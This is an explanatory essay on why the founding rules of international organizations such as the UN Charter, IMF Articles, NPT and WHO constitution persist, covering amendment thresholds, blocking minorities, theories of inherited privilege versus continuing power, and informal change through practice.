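# Why the founding rules of international organizations are hard to change, and what that means for an international AI body

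## Founding rules and the legal steps needed to change them

States create an international organization by concluding a constituent treaty, which serves as the organization's constitution. For the United Nations (UN), this is the Charter. For the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency, it is the Articles of Agreement. The founding rules are the treaty's provisions on who may join, who votes and with what weight, which members hold special rights, and how members may later change any of this. Some of these rules have long outlasted the conditions that produced them, and governments have spent decades trying to revise them.

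### Three rules that have lasted

The UN Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members that serve two-year terms. Under the United Nations Charter, a decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes, including the "concurring votes" of the permanent five. A no vote from any permanent member, known as a veto, therefore defeats a resolution even if the other fourteen members support it. The Charter lists the five by name, which makes them a closed class, meaning a privileged category that no new state can enter because a list of names or a past date defines it.

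The IMF uses weighted voting, in which members have unequal numbers of votes. Each member has a quota, its assigned financial share in the Fund, which determines most of its votes. A member gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (the Fund's unit of account) in its quota, plus basic votes, which are equal for all members. In the wording published by the Parliament of Australia, basic votes make up 5.502 percent of the total, or about 0.03 percent for each of the 191 members. Setting quotas therefore also distributed power. The original schedule in the *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* set quotas of 2,750 million dollars for the United States, 1,300 million for the United Kingdom and 400 million for India.

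The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its parties into two groups. Nuclear-weapon states agree not to transfer nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other parties agree not to acquire them and to accept inspection. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (U.S. Department of State, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China met that deadline. India first tested in 1974, so it does not qualify, and neither can any state that first tests later.

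Unlike the Charter and the IMF Articles, the NPT did not set up an organization of its own, so it has no secretariat or council. Three depositary governments (the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia, which succeeded the Soviet Union) keep the official documents, circulate proposed amendments and convene conferences to consider them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an older body with its own founding treaty, the Statute of 1956, carries out the inspections. The Statute reserves some of the seats on the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors for the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy".

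### From proposal to entry into force

An amendment passes through four stages, of which proposal is the easiest. Any party to the NPT or member of the IAEA may propose one, as may any member, governor or the Executive Board at the IMF. The IAEA's Director General must circulate the text ninety days before the General Conference considers it, and the NPT depositaries must call a conference once a third of the parties ask for one.

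Adoption is the vote by which members' representatives approve the text. How hard it is to win depends largely on whether the majority is counted from all members or only from those who vote. The Charter requires two-thirds of all members of the General Assembly, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting against. The IAEA requires two-thirds of those present and voting, so an absence does not count against the proposal.

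The next step is ratification, which some treaties call acceptance. This is a state's formal consent to be bound, usually given after approval at home. It exposes an amendment, or a new treaty, to the domestic politics of every state whose consent is needed. American ratification of the NPT, for example, took twenty months, even though nobody reopened the text in that time. According to the U.S. Department of State, President Johnson sent the treaty to the Senate on 9 July 1968, eight days after signing. In August the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and the Senate adjourned without a vote. President Nixon asked again in February 1969, the Senate consented in March, Nixon ratified the treaty in November, and the United States deposited the ratification document in March 1970.

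An amendment takes effect once enough states have submitted their ratifications. The General Assembly adopted the first amendments to the UN Charter on 17 December 1963. In April 1964, the Secretary-General pointed out in a note to foreign ministers that neither the Charter nor the Assembly's resolutions designated anyone to receive the ratifications. The amendments took effect on 31 August 1965.

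An amendment to the UN Charter, the IMF Articles or the IAEA Statute binds every member once it takes effect, including those that voted against it or never ratified it. A member that objects may leave the IMF or the IAEA, but the Charter has no withdrawal clause. An amendment to the NPT binds only the parties that ratify it. If the parties moved the treaty's 1967 cutoff for nuclear-weapon states, the old definition would still apply to those that had not ratified the change, and a newly admitted state would be a nuclear-weapon state in relation to some parties but not others.

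### Thresholds and blocking minorities

The amendment threshold is the number of states, the share of votes and the consent of any named states that a change requires. The blocking minority is the smallest state or group of states whose refusal stops a decision. The table gives both, calculated for 193 UN members, 191 IMF members and 181 IAEA members.

| Treaty and article | Adoption | Ratification or acceptance | Count at present membership | Blocking minority | Effect on members that reject it |
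|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter, Article 108 | Two-thirds of all General Assembly members | Two-thirds of members, including all five permanent members | 129 of 193 at each stage | One permanent member at ratification; otherwise 65 members | Binding |
| UN Charter, Article 109 | Two-thirds vote of a review conference | As Article 108 | 129 Assembly members and any 9 of 15 Council members to call the conference; 129 ratifications | 65 Assembly members or 7 Council members can prevent the conference; at ratification, as Article 108 | Binding |
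| IMF Articles, Article XXVIII | Approval by the Board of Governors | Three-fifths of members with 85 percent of the votes | 115 of 191, with 85 percent | Members with more than 15 percent of the votes (the United States alone), or any 77 members | Binding |
| IMF Articles, Article XXVIII(b), three protected rules | Approval by the Board of Governors | Every member | 191 of 191 | Any one member | Does not arise |
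| NPT, Article VIII | Majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state party and every party on the IAEA Board | The same majority and the same named consents | 96 parties | One nuclear-weapon state or one party on the Board; otherwise about half the parties | Not binding |
| IAEA Statute, Article XVIII | Two-thirds of members present and voting | Two-thirds of all members | 121 of 181 | Just over a third of those voting at adoption; 61 members at acceptance | Binding, with a right to withdraw |

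An amendment to the United Nations Charter must be ratified by two-thirds of the 193 member states (129), including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Any permanent member can therefore block an amendment, including one that would remove its veto. Article 109 also allows a general conference to review the Charter. No permanent member can prevent the conference by its vote alone, but any changes the conference recommends require the same ratifications.

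Article XXVIII of the IMF Articles of Agreement requires three-fifths of the members, with 85 percent of the votes, to accept an amendment. It names no state, but any member with more than 15 percent of the votes can block an amendment alone. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement* tracks the amendment that enlarged basic votes, which members began accepting in September 2008. By 27 January 2011, 113 members had accepted, enough for three-fifths at the time, but they held only about 84.5 percent of the votes. A month later, the Czech Republic, with 0.38 percent, accepted and raised the total to 85.04 percent. The United States then held 16.74 percent, so all other members together held only 83.26 percent, too little to pass the amendment. The US share has stayed above 15 percent since. Saudi Arabia, with 3.16 percent, was not among the 117 members that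 had accepted, but the amendment still bound it.

Three IMF rules are even harder to change because every member must agree: the right to withdraw, the rule that a member's quota cannot change without its consent, and the rule that the fixed exchange value of a member's currency can change only if that member proposes it. The 85 percent requirement also covers decisions other than amendments, including creating special drawing rights and expelling a member, according to an IMF list of special majorities. The World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement* set the same three-fifths and 85 percent thresholds for amendments.

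An amendment to the NPT needs the fewest approvals, but it is also the one that the largest number of states can block alone. The treaty has 190 or 191 parties, depending on whether one counts North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, and a majority is 96 either way. That majority must include all five nuclear-weapon states and every other party that sat on the IAEA's 35-seat Board when the amendment was circulated. Board members outside the NPT, such as India, have no veto. Most seats rotate. Togo won one for 2025–2027 (IAEA, 2025), and Honduras and Malaysia won seats in September 2026 (Yicai, *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国*, 2026). An amendment circulated today would need all three to approve and ratify it, even if they left the Board before ratifying.

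The IAEA's *Statute* has been amended three times, and no state can block an amendment alone at the acceptance stage. But a fourth amendment, on the composition of the Board, dates from 1999 and has still not entered into force, according to Mayhew's *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026). One difficulty is that the threshold rises with the membership. In 1971 an amendment needed 68 acceptances from 102 members, according to the IAEA (1971). In June 2025 the pending amendment had 68 acceptances, and the IAEA (2025) put the requirement at 120. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* lists two more acceptances since then, by Niger and Senegal. Membership has meanwhile reached 181, according to Wikipedia's *Member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, which raises the requirement to 121.

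Roughly 110 members have therefore not accepted the amendment, though they may not have objected to it. Under all four treaties, a government that never ratifies counts the same as one that refuses, so a blocking minority can consist largely of governments that are indifferent. None of the four amendment articles sets a deadline after which a pending amendment lapses.

Each of the four treaties contains a review clause, which requires members to re-examine a rule at a set time, or at least to consider doing so. If they disagree, the rule stays in force. The IMF must review quotas at least every five years, according to the text that Justice Canada publishes. The IAEA had to put a general review of its Statute on the agenda of its fifth annual session, and the UN had to put a Charter review conference on the agenda of the General Assembly's tenth. The NPT provided for a review conference after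 five years, and for more if a majority of the parties wanted them.

An expiry clause ends a rule or treaty at a set time unless members renew it. The NPT came close to having one, because its parties had to decide after twenty-five years whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. A simple majority could decide, without the consent of any particular state, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. Some other treaties have an adjustment procedure, which lets members change technical parts by vote without every member having to ratify the change.

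### Four outcomes

People who say that a founding rule has or has not changed may mean different things, so it helps to distinguish four outcomes.

A founding text may stay unchanged despite long negotiations. The General Assembly decided in September 2008 to open negotiations on enlarging the Security Council and has renewed them at every session since. The United Nations' *Reform of the Security Council* lists meetings as late as June 2026, but the negotiations have produced no amendment. The lack of an amendment is only weak evidence of what is preventing one. The obstacle may be lock-in, where those who benefit from a rule can block its revision even after the reasons for it have gone. It may be path dependence, where an early choice makes later departures harder or less likely, whether or not anyone holds a veto. Or the members may disagree about what should replace the rule.

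An organization's rules can change without changing the distribution of power. The original IMF Articles, which GovInfo reproduces, required four-fifths of the votes to change quotas, so blocking a change took more than 20 percent. The United States held 31 percent of the original quotas. Its later voting share of 16.74 percent would have been too small to block a change under that rule, but members had meanwhile raised the requirement to 85 percent, so it kept its veto. The higher requirement also helped some other members. In 2011 Germany, France and the United Kingdom together held 15.57 percent, enough to block a change under the 85 percent rule but not under the old one. The 1965 amendments to the UN Charter had a mixed effect. They enlarged the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen, which let more states serve, and raised the votes needed for a decision from seven to nine,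 but they kept the requirement that the five permanent members concur.

Practice can also change while the text stays the same. The Security Council has long let decisions pass when a permanent member abstains, although the Charter's phrase "concurring votes", read literally, would seem to require each permanent member to vote in favour.

Finally, states may leave a rule unchanged and take the matter to another body. During the NPT negotiations, states without nuclear weapons wanted guarantees against nuclear attack. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain judged a treaty clause too complicated, and in March 1968 they offered a Security Council resolution and declarations of their own instead. Later, states impatient with the pace of disarmament under the NPT went to the General Assembly, which convened a conference that adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017. The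 five nuclear-weapon states did not join that treaty, and the NPT's 1967 cutoff for nuclear-weapon status remains in force.

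## Two explanations of persistence: inherited privilege and continuing power

Political scientists have two main explanations for why a founding rule outlasts the balance of power that produced it. Historical institutionalists, who study how early decisions limit later ones, emphasize inherited privilege. They argue that the rule gives some members an advantage, which those members use to keep it in place even after power has shifted. Scholars who treat organizations as bargains between self-interested states emphasize continuing power. They argue that the rule lasts because it still suits the states that now have the power to change it, ignore it or leave the organization.

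### How an early advantage can grow

Much of the theory of path dependence in politics comes from Paul Pierson, an American political scientist who adapted the economists' idea of increasing returns. A keyboard layout becomes more useful as more people learn to type on it, so typists may keep it even if a better layout exists. Similarly, once diplomats have learned an international organization's procedures and ministries have organized their work around them, switching can be a lot of work for every member, including those that dislike the current procedures.

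In *The path-dependent design of international organizations*, Hanrieder (2015) describes another mechanism, "power-driven path dependence", in which the returns go to particular members or offices rather than to everyone. The mechanism starts with the rights that founders grant. A veto over amendments is especially durable because it is, in Pierson's term, "self-referencing": nobody can remove it without its holders' consent. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold such a veto. Hanrieder argues that an organization's departments can also entrench themselves by forming alliances with the states that gain most from their work.

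If governments cared only about the benefits of cooperation, they would give up a privilege whenever this made the organization work better for everyone. Hanrieder assumes that they also value control over future decisions and will accept losses to keep it. The European Union's Lisbon Treaty, for example, provided for a smaller European Commission, but when Croatia joined in 2013 the member states decided to keep one commissioner per country until 2019. *Historical Institutionalism in International Relations* (Fioretos 2011) urged scholars of world politics to take up the historical approach, and Hanrieder cites it for the idea that governments can be attached to past arrangements. Her own argument does not require such attachment, because even a rational, farsighted government may have good reason to defend a privilege.

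Privileges grow because reformers need the cooperation of the people who hold them. The head of an international organization has often promised reforms to win election and has only a few years to deliver them, while those able to block the reforms can wait. The reformer therefore wins their cooperation by giving them new powers or money, which leaves them stronger when the next reformer arrives. Hanrieder finds the same pattern in Fritz Scharpf's work on West Germany, where the federal government paid for the support of the regional governments and saw its share of total revenue fall from 53 percent in 1970 to 48 percent in 1983. Schneider (2011) makes a related argument about the European Union in *Weak States and Institutionalized Bargaining Power in International Organizations*. Weak members do badly in routine bargaining, where political and economic leverage decides who gets what, but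 they do better when a reform such as enlargement needs their consent, because they can threaten to block it.

Path dependence in this sense still allows change. Hanrieder expects reforms that add to an early privilege to succeed and last, and reforms that would reduce it to fail.

### Regional power in the World Health Organization

Hanrieder tests the theory on the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. It has a headquarters in Geneva and six regional organizations, each with its own committee of member states and its own elected director. Other UN agencies have regional offices but give them less autonomy. Development agencies and UN inspectors have repeatedly criticized the arrangement. They found that the regional offices absorbed money meant for work in individual countries, that politics rather than need guided spending, and that the offices did not cooperate with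 each other or with Geneva.

The arrangement owes much to the Pan American Sanitary Bureau, which had been the health agency of almost all American states since 1902. Diplomats met in Paris in March 1946 to draft a constitution for the WHO. Britain and France wanted regional offices that would only supply headquarters with information on epidemics and advice on regional matters. The United States proposed an autonomous Pan American bureau and dependent offices everywhere else. At the conference that settled the text later that year, 20 of the 51 delegations came from members of the bureau, and they blocked every attempt to dissolve it into the WHO.

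Under the resulting compromise, the bureau would "in due course be integrated" with the WHO by mutual consent, but the constitution set no date. The rules were stricter elsewhere. New regional organizations were to be "integral parts" of the WHO, and the central Executive Board would appoint their directors in agreement with the regional committees.

The bureau strengthened its position while the WHO waited for the 26 ratifications it needed. The drafters had expected these within months, but they took until April 1948, partly because of the early Cold War. The bureau advised its members not to ratify until it had reached an agreement with the WHO. Its new director, Fred Soper, raised money to make the bureau too big for the WHO to absorb, and in 1947 it became part of a new Pan American Sanitary Organization. The WHO had only a small interim commission to negotiate for it. By 1949 it had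 accepted an agreement under which the Pan American organization serves as the WHO's regional office for the Americas but keeps its name and independence. WHO leaders thought this violated the constitution and looked for ways to integrate the organization fully, but the agreement has remained in force.

The other five regions, all established by 1952, followed the Pan American example. They chose their own directors and informed headquarters in Geneva, and the Executive Board confirmed the choices. The directors also prepared the regional budgets, so governments that needed assistance went to them. In 1950, under pressure from the regional offices, the WHO raised regional allocations by 20 percent and devoted the whole increase to governments' requests for assistance. Many governments now had a practical reason to defend regional autonomy.

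New Zealand in 1956, Australia in 1958 and Ireland in 1964 each tried to give the central bodies more say over the regional directors. Their proposals included having each region submit several candidates and letting the Executive Board and the director-general make the final choice. The regional committees mostly rejected them. The Board debated the proposals at length and agreed only to keep the matter "under study".

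The WHO's regional offices gained the most power under Halfdan Mahler, director-general from 1973 to 1988. Mahler wanted governments to shift resources from expensive hospitals to basic health care in communities, a programme that 134 states endorsed at Alma-Ata in 1978. He needed the regional offices to carry it out, but they were reluctant to rearrange their budgets. He therefore let the regional directors allocate their share of the budget and award fellowships without central oversight, and gave them control over almost all regional appointments except those at the highest professional grade. He acknowledged that this might look risky. Few countries adopted the programme, but the regions kept their new powers. In 1987 Mahler complained to the World Health Assembly that members too often treated decentralization as "a blank cheque for pocket money".

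That year the United States and Guyana proposed that the director-general nominate the regional directors. Although the United States contributed more to the WHO's budget than any other member, many members of the Executive Board opposed the idea and the Board reached no agreement. Some of them had a personal stake, since Board members from developing countries often relied on the regional directors for their next job.

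Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former Norwegian prime minister backed by the donor states, made the most ambitious attempt after becoming director-general in 1998. She merged more than 50 headquarters programmes into nine groups, asked the regional offices to draw up budgets jointly with them, and claimed control over some appointments within countries. The regional offices hardly took part in the joint budgeting, and in some regions, such as Africa, budgets barely changed. Brundtland left after one term. Her successor, Jong-Wook Lee, aimed to spend about 70 percent of the WHO's money in regions and countries, and in 2010 Margaret Chan gave the regional directors the senior appointments that Mahler had withheld.

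This record fits the prediction of change in one direction, and American preferences do not explain it. The American delegates in 1946 had instructions to "assure the supremacy" of the WHO in worldwide matters, and the United States later pressed the bureau's members to ratify the constitution without reservations. In 1948 it and other states tried to postpone the creation of regions but lost the vote. The case also suggests that lock-in does not require a high amendment threshold. The constitution already gave the Executive Board the power to appoint regional directors, so the reformers needed the Board's agreement rather than an amendment, and they could not get it.

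But the Board's refusal is also consistent with the rival explanation. Governments that received assistance through the regional offices had votes in the WHO and kept benefiting from the arrangement, so it may have lasted because it served enough current members rather than because of a bargain from the 1940s. Hanrieder concedes that no coalition of major powers had threatened to leave unless the WHO centralized. The United States did give notice of withdrawal in January 2025, but its main complaints concerned the Covid-19 pandemic and the size of its dues, not the regional offices. Hanrieder also calls the WHO an extreme case, so the study can show how power-driven path dependence works but not how common it is.

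### Rules that still serve powerful states

The explanation by continuing power starts from the fact that no one can force a state to join an organization, and a powerful state can usually leave without serious harm to itself. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) argues that states design organizations to solve particular problems, and take part only if they gain over the long run. A rule must be "incentive compatible", meaning that the states that have to follow and enforce it have their own reasons to do so. If it stops meeting this condition, states will change it, abandon it or move the issue to another organization. For example, the countries that generate most patents wanted stronger enforcement of intellectual property rights, so they moved the issue from the World Intellectual Property Organization to the World Trade Organization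 (WTO).

The theory consists of sixteen conjectures that link features of a problem to features of an organization. Problems differ in how many states are involved, how unequal those states are, how tempted they are to cheat, how sharply they disagree over who gets what, and how much is uncertain. Organizations differ in membership, scope, centralization, control and flexibility. Control includes voting rules, and the theory predicts that votes will be more unequal where members' contributions are more unequal. It also predicts more flexibility where the future is harder to foresee. Founders may then add expiry clauses, or escape clauses, which let a member suspend an obligation in special circumstances. Commodity agreements typically expire after five to seven years. On this view, a rule without such a clause may be rigid because its founders wanted it to be.

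Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *Rational Design*, compared the conjectures with eight case studies. Nearly 70 percent of the findings strongly supported a conjecture and about 11 percent strongly contradicted one. Support was thinner for the conjectures about control, which only four of the 37 findings addressed. Two studies supported the conjecture that states seek more control when the future is uncertain, and one gave qualified support to the link between unequal contributions and unequal votes. The fourth finding contradicted the conjecture that individual states have less control in larger groups. Koremenos and colleagues did not test their theory against rival ones, and they concluded that power needed fuller analysis. The project was also mainly about why states choose a design, rather than why the design remains after conditions change.

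John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) gives a reason why a leading state might want rules that outlast its dominance. A state that has just won a major war has more power than it can expect to keep. If it takes whatever it can, weaker states will resist, and its gains will shrink as it declines. Ikenberry argues that it does better to accept rules that limit how it uses its power and give others a say. In return, weaker states accept an order that favours it. Leaving or replacing that order becomes difficult, so the leading state keeps some of its advantage after its power has faded.

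Ikenberry therefore agrees with the historical institutionalists that rules can survive a shift in power. But while in Hanrieder's theory the privileged defend a rule against members that would be better off without it, Ikenberry expects weaker states to defend the rule as well, because it protects them from domination.

In *The Cooptation Dilemma*, Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues (2024) doubt that such bargains are stable. In their account, states outside an exclusive institution challenge it, and the leading state admits them to contain the challenge. As membership grows, the leading state loses control and turns to more exclusive alternatives. They trace this sequence in American opposition to the WTO. If they are right, a leading state can turn against an institution it built even if the founding rules have not changed.

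### Vetoes and exit clauses as insurance

*Insuring the Weak* (Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, 2024) is about what weak states should demand, whereas Ikenberry focuses on what a strong state should offer. Weak states have leverage before they join an organization because it is usually less effective and less legitimate without them. They also know that stronger members may later change its policies at their expense, so they want insurance. This can be a veto over unwelcome changes or an exit clause that lets them leave legally.

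*Insuring the weak*, an earlier version of the study by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, presents this reasoning as a game between a core bloc that can win votes and a weak bloc that cannot. The weak bloc gains θ from the policies that members agree on at the founding. The core then proposes a new policy that transfers an amount x from the weak bloc to itself, and the weak bloc can accept the policy, leave or, if it has a veto, block it. If the weak bloc leaves without a legal right to do so, it loses w, which includes the damage to its reputation. In the simplest case, where breaking the rules brings no extra benefit, the results for θ = 10 and w = 4 are as follows.

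| Safeguard | Most that the core can take | What the weak bloc is left with |
|---|---|---|
| None | θ + w = 14 | −4 |
| Exit clause | θ = 10 | 0 |
| Veto | 0 | θ = 10 |

Without a safeguard, the weak bloc accepts a loss of up to 4, because it would lose 4 by leaving. It would have been better off never joining, so it will stay out if it foresees this. An exit clause lets it leave without losing anything, so the core can take no more than the weak bloc gained by joining. A veto protects the whole gain. The weak bloc would prefer a veto, but an exit clause is enough to get it to join and leaves the core with more, so a core that can dictate terms offers an exit clause. Daßler and colleagues add that, in practice, norms and imperfect information would probably stop the core from taking everything.

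Daßler and colleagues call the two safeguards substitutes because either one makes the other less necessary. They make an exception for cases where a state can gain a great deal by leaving while the others remain bound. The core then has to treat the weak bloc well enough to keep it in, so the weak bloc may join without either safeguard.

To test the theory, they combined existing data on the voting rules and exit clauses in founding treaties. They treated a unanimity rule as a veto for every member. The published study covers organizations created between 1945 and 2005. The earlier version runs to 2014 and gives these counts for 264 organizations:

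| Voting rule at founding | Organizations | With an exit clause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 94 | 39 | 41% |
| Majority, one vote per state | 122 | 70 | 57% |
| Weighted voting | 48 | 37 | 77% |

Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans report the same three percentages in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, a summary of the published study. They also quote a US State Department adviser who saw the purpose of an exit clause in the same way when states founded the IMF. The adviser thought small members' right to withdraw "acts as a brake" on larger ones.

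The association remained when Daßler and colleagues accounted for other differences between organizations, such as their subject and number of members. In that model, which covers 171 organizations, the probability of an exit clause is about 40 percent under unanimity and almost 70 percent under other voting rules. Exit clauses were also more common where the founders were more unequal in material power, which the researchers measured by population, steel production, energy use and military strength.

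These figures do not prove that founders traded vetoes for exit clauses. Founders settled both at the same time, and something else about the organization may have influenced both. Daßler and colleagues do not claim causation. The pattern also has many exceptions, since 63 of the 170 organizations without a unanimity rule have no exit clause either. Strong incentives to defect might explain this, but the study found no association between exit clauses and enforcement functions, which it used as a proxy for those incentives. The WHO is one of the 63, though the United States reserved a right to leave when it joined in 1948.

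The data also describe each treaty at its founding, so they are only indirect evidence about persistence. They suggest that a veto that now looks like a relic may still be why a state is willing to take part. The same would apply to a right of exit, even one that nobody uses. In the model, the core limits its demands because the weak bloc could leave, so the exit clause has an effect even if no one leaves or threatens to.

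Daßler and colleagues expect this balance to fail when power shifts. Declining powers lose votes and find it harder to build majorities, so they turn to vetoes and exit clauses to extract concessions or obstruct the organization. Daßler and colleagues suggest compensating both declining and rising powers, perhaps with special vetoes or positions in the bureaucracy. But if Hanrieder is right, this compensation could become another privilege that is hard to withdraw.

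There is some evidence that organizations respond when a powerful state leaves. Von Borzyskowski and colleagues studied withdrawals from 532 organizations since 1909. Withdrawals in general did not end an organization, although losing a founding member could hasten its end. When an economically powerful state left, this seemed to help the organization survive, often because it reformed or the state came back. This supports the continuing-power explanation, but only for cases in which a state left. The withdrawals do not include states that stayed because they would lose too much by leaving, which is the situation path dependence would produce.

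### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a treaty gives a state a veto over amendments and stays unchanged for forty years while that state grows steadily weaker. Both explanations are consistent with this outcome. A historical institutionalist can say the state used its veto, or would have used it, to protect its position. A rational institutionalist can say the other members still gain more from the state's participation than they would from removing its privilege.

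A lack of open conflict does not help decide between the two explanations. Reformers who expect a veto may never make a proposal, and Hanrieder notes that studying only explicit attempts at reform misses these cases. Powerful members that expect others to leave may moderate their demands, as in Daßler and colleagues' model. Either way, the archives would contain few proposals and few threats.

Privilege can also be hard to separate from power, because a privileged position may bring money, information and allies, which then count as current power. The WHO's regional directors had influence in the 1980s partly because earlier decisions had given them control of budgets. Measuring their power only at that point would not show that it came partly from those decisions.

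Koremenos and colleagues accept that organizations rarely adapt immediately when power shifts, and mention that Japan and Germany have been unable to reverse their exclusion from permanent seats on the Security Council. Unless their theory specifies how long the delay can last, its defenders can treat any outdated rule as one that has not adapted yet. Hanrieder's theory has a similar weakness because she describes path-dependent arrangements as only relatively irreversible, so a successful reform need not count against it.

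The two explanations make different predictions about who stops a reform, how they do it, and what happens when a state's formal rights no longer match its power.

| After power has shifted | Inherited privilege | Continuing power |
|---|---|---|
| A state that has become weak but still holds a veto over amendments | Keeps its privilege | Loses it or makes concessions to keep it |
| A state that has become strong but has no special rights | Fails to change the rule and finds leaving too costly | Wins a revision or compensation, sets up a rival body, or leaves |
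| Opponents that stop a reform | Holders of formal rights, by using those rights | States whose money or participation the organization needs, with or without a veto |
| The privilege over several rounds of reform | Grows as reformers trade concessions for consent | Follows changes in power, with some delay |
| A lower amendment threshold | Makes reform much more likely | Makes little difference while powerful states still object |

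The most useful cases for comparing the two explanations are those in which a state has formal rights or current power, but not both. If a state has both a veto and the means to damage an organization by leaving, its success in blocking reform does not show which one mattered. If a weak state keeps a privilege that stronger states want to abolish, that suggests inherited privilege matters, whereas a strong state without a veto stopping a reform that has enough votes to pass suggests continuing power does.

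Whether a rule persists also depends on how dissatisfied powers respond to it. *How Negative Institutional Power Moderates Contestation* (Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Kruck, 2024) found in twelve case studies that the ability to block decisions influences how such states challenge an institution. A state that stops trying to amend a rule and creates a rival organization may still not have accepted the rule. Its departure may also weaken the old organization enough to make the remaining members reconsider the rule.

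Ikenberry's argument also predicts that a rule can survive the decline of its sponsoring state, so it needs a separate test. The test is whether states without special rights defend the rule when they have a realistic chance to change it. If they support it only because the alternatives are blocked, the case looks more like inherited privilege.

Both explanations may be partly right. Hanrieder herself argues that path dependence filters the influence of outside power without eliminating it. Formal rights would then determine how difficult a reform is, and current power would determine whether any state is able and willing to push it through. A rule could survive decades of complaints and failed proposals, then change quickly once a state that the others cannot do without is prepared to leave.

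## The view that practice changes while the text stays

A third position holds that whether a founding rule stays in force matters less than both explanations in the previous section assume, because members that cannot amend a treaty find other ways to change what it does. They can interpret its words differently, add a procedure or a fund beside it, or go to another body. Baccarini (2018), in *Informal Reform of the United Nations Security Council*, accepts that the Council's composition and voting rules are locked in, but argues that the Council has adapted anyway through continuous informal change.

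Hanrieder, whose study of the WHO supports the inherited-privilege explanation, also explains when to expect such changes in *Gradual change in international organisations* (2014). She separates formal power, such as votes and vetoes, from material power, such as money, troops and markets. Reformers with both can change the rules. Those with money but too few votes add new parts beside the old ones, which she calls layering. In the 1960s, for example, Catholic countries opposed work on population planning at the WHO, so supporters of the work created a special programme that relied on voluntary donations and ran largely outside the normal decision-making bodies.

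Reformers who have votes but no money can pass a reform, and powerful states may then take their money elsewhere. The organization keeps its rules but loses influence, which Hanrieder calls drift. After the WHO's members endorsed a list of essential medicines in the late 1970s, the United States withheld contributions, and donors increasingly turned to the World Bank and to partnerships with private companies.

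### Reading the Charter differently

*Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), an International Court of Justice advisory opinion on Namibia, upheld the Security Council's practice of treating a permanent member's abstention as a "concurring" vote. South Africa had argued that the Council's request for the opinion was invalid because two permanent members had abstained. The Court rejected this argument. It found that the Council's presidents and members had long and consistently treated a voluntary abstention as no obstacle to adopting a resolution, and that UN members had generally accepted this.

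The Court also noted that the practice continued unchanged after the 1965 amendment of the same article. Members could have used that amendment to correct the text if they had objected to the practice, but they left the word "concurring" in place. A permanent member can now distance itself from a resolution by abstaining without defeating it, while a vote against still defeats it.

Practice has also removed a limit on the permanent members. The same paragraph of the Charter requires any Council member that is party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, though not from votes on sanctions or force. *Living with the Veto* (2026), published by Security Council Report, a research organization that follows the Council, cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951 and sixteen failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. Compliance has been extremely rare since 1960.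 The Namibia opinion made the duty easier to avoid, because the Court held that it applies only if the Council has first determined that a dispute exists. Informal change can therefore favour powerful states as well as restrain them.

Two of the five permanent seats have changed hands without an amendment. In October 1971 the General Assembly decided that the People's Republic of China, rather than the government on Taiwan, represented China. The Assembly treated this as a question about which government spoke for an existing member, so no permanent member could veto the decision. In December 1991 Russia told the Secretary-General that it would continue the Soviet Union's membership, and the other members accepted this. The Charter still lists the "Republic of China" and the "Union of Soviet Socialist Republics".

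The change in China's representation had large effects. The government on Taiwan cast one veto in its years on the Council. According to Security Council Report, the People's Republic had cast 20 by the end of 2025, including 15 since 2007, all together with Russia. But the Council still had five permanent seats, each with a veto. Japan, Germany and India cannot gain permanent seats the same way, because none of them can claim to represent a state that already has one.

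The two cases also point to different explanations of persistence. In 1971 a government that controlled far more people and territory took the seat from a weaker one, as the continuing-power explanation predicts. In 1991 Russia took over the seat the Soviet Union had won in 1945, even though its economy was collapsing. This looks more like inherited privilege, although Russia also kept the Soviet nuclear arsenal.

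### Taking a vetoed question to the General Assembly

The Assembly adopted a procedure called Uniting for Peace in November 1950, when the Council was deadlocked over the Korean War. If disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from acting, the Assembly may recommend collective measures, including armed force. Either body can call an emergency special session of the Assembly. In the Council this takes nine votes, and no permanent member can veto the decision because it is procedural. The session's recommendations need a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

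The Council has referred eight deadlocked questions to the Assembly in this way, most recently Ukraine in February 2022, and the Assembly has itself invoked the procedure five times. Some of the resulting resolutions had practical effects. In November 2022 the Assembly recommended a register of the damage Russia had caused in Ukraine, and the Council of Europe, a separate organization, set one up six months later. But the Assembly can only recommend, while the Security Council can impose obligations on every UN member. The Assembly has recommended force under the procedure once, over Korea in February 1951, and scholars disagree about whether it was merely endorsing what the Council had already decided.

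The Uniting for Peace procedure has also become less necessary. The Assembly now meets all year and discusses matters that are still before the Council. In 2016, without invoking the procedure, it created a body to collect evidence of serious crimes in Syria, after Russia had repeatedly vetoed Council resolutions on Syria.

Since 2022 every veto has led to a discussion in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly's resolution *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (2022) requires its president to call a debate within ten working days, unless an emergency special session is already dealing with the matter. Liechtenstein and a group of other states promoted the resolution after years of deadlock over Syria, Ukraine and the Middle East. The state that cast the veto may speak first. It does not have to explain itself, but when Security Council Report reviewed the debates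 in March 2026, every state that had cast a veto under the rule had chosen to speak.

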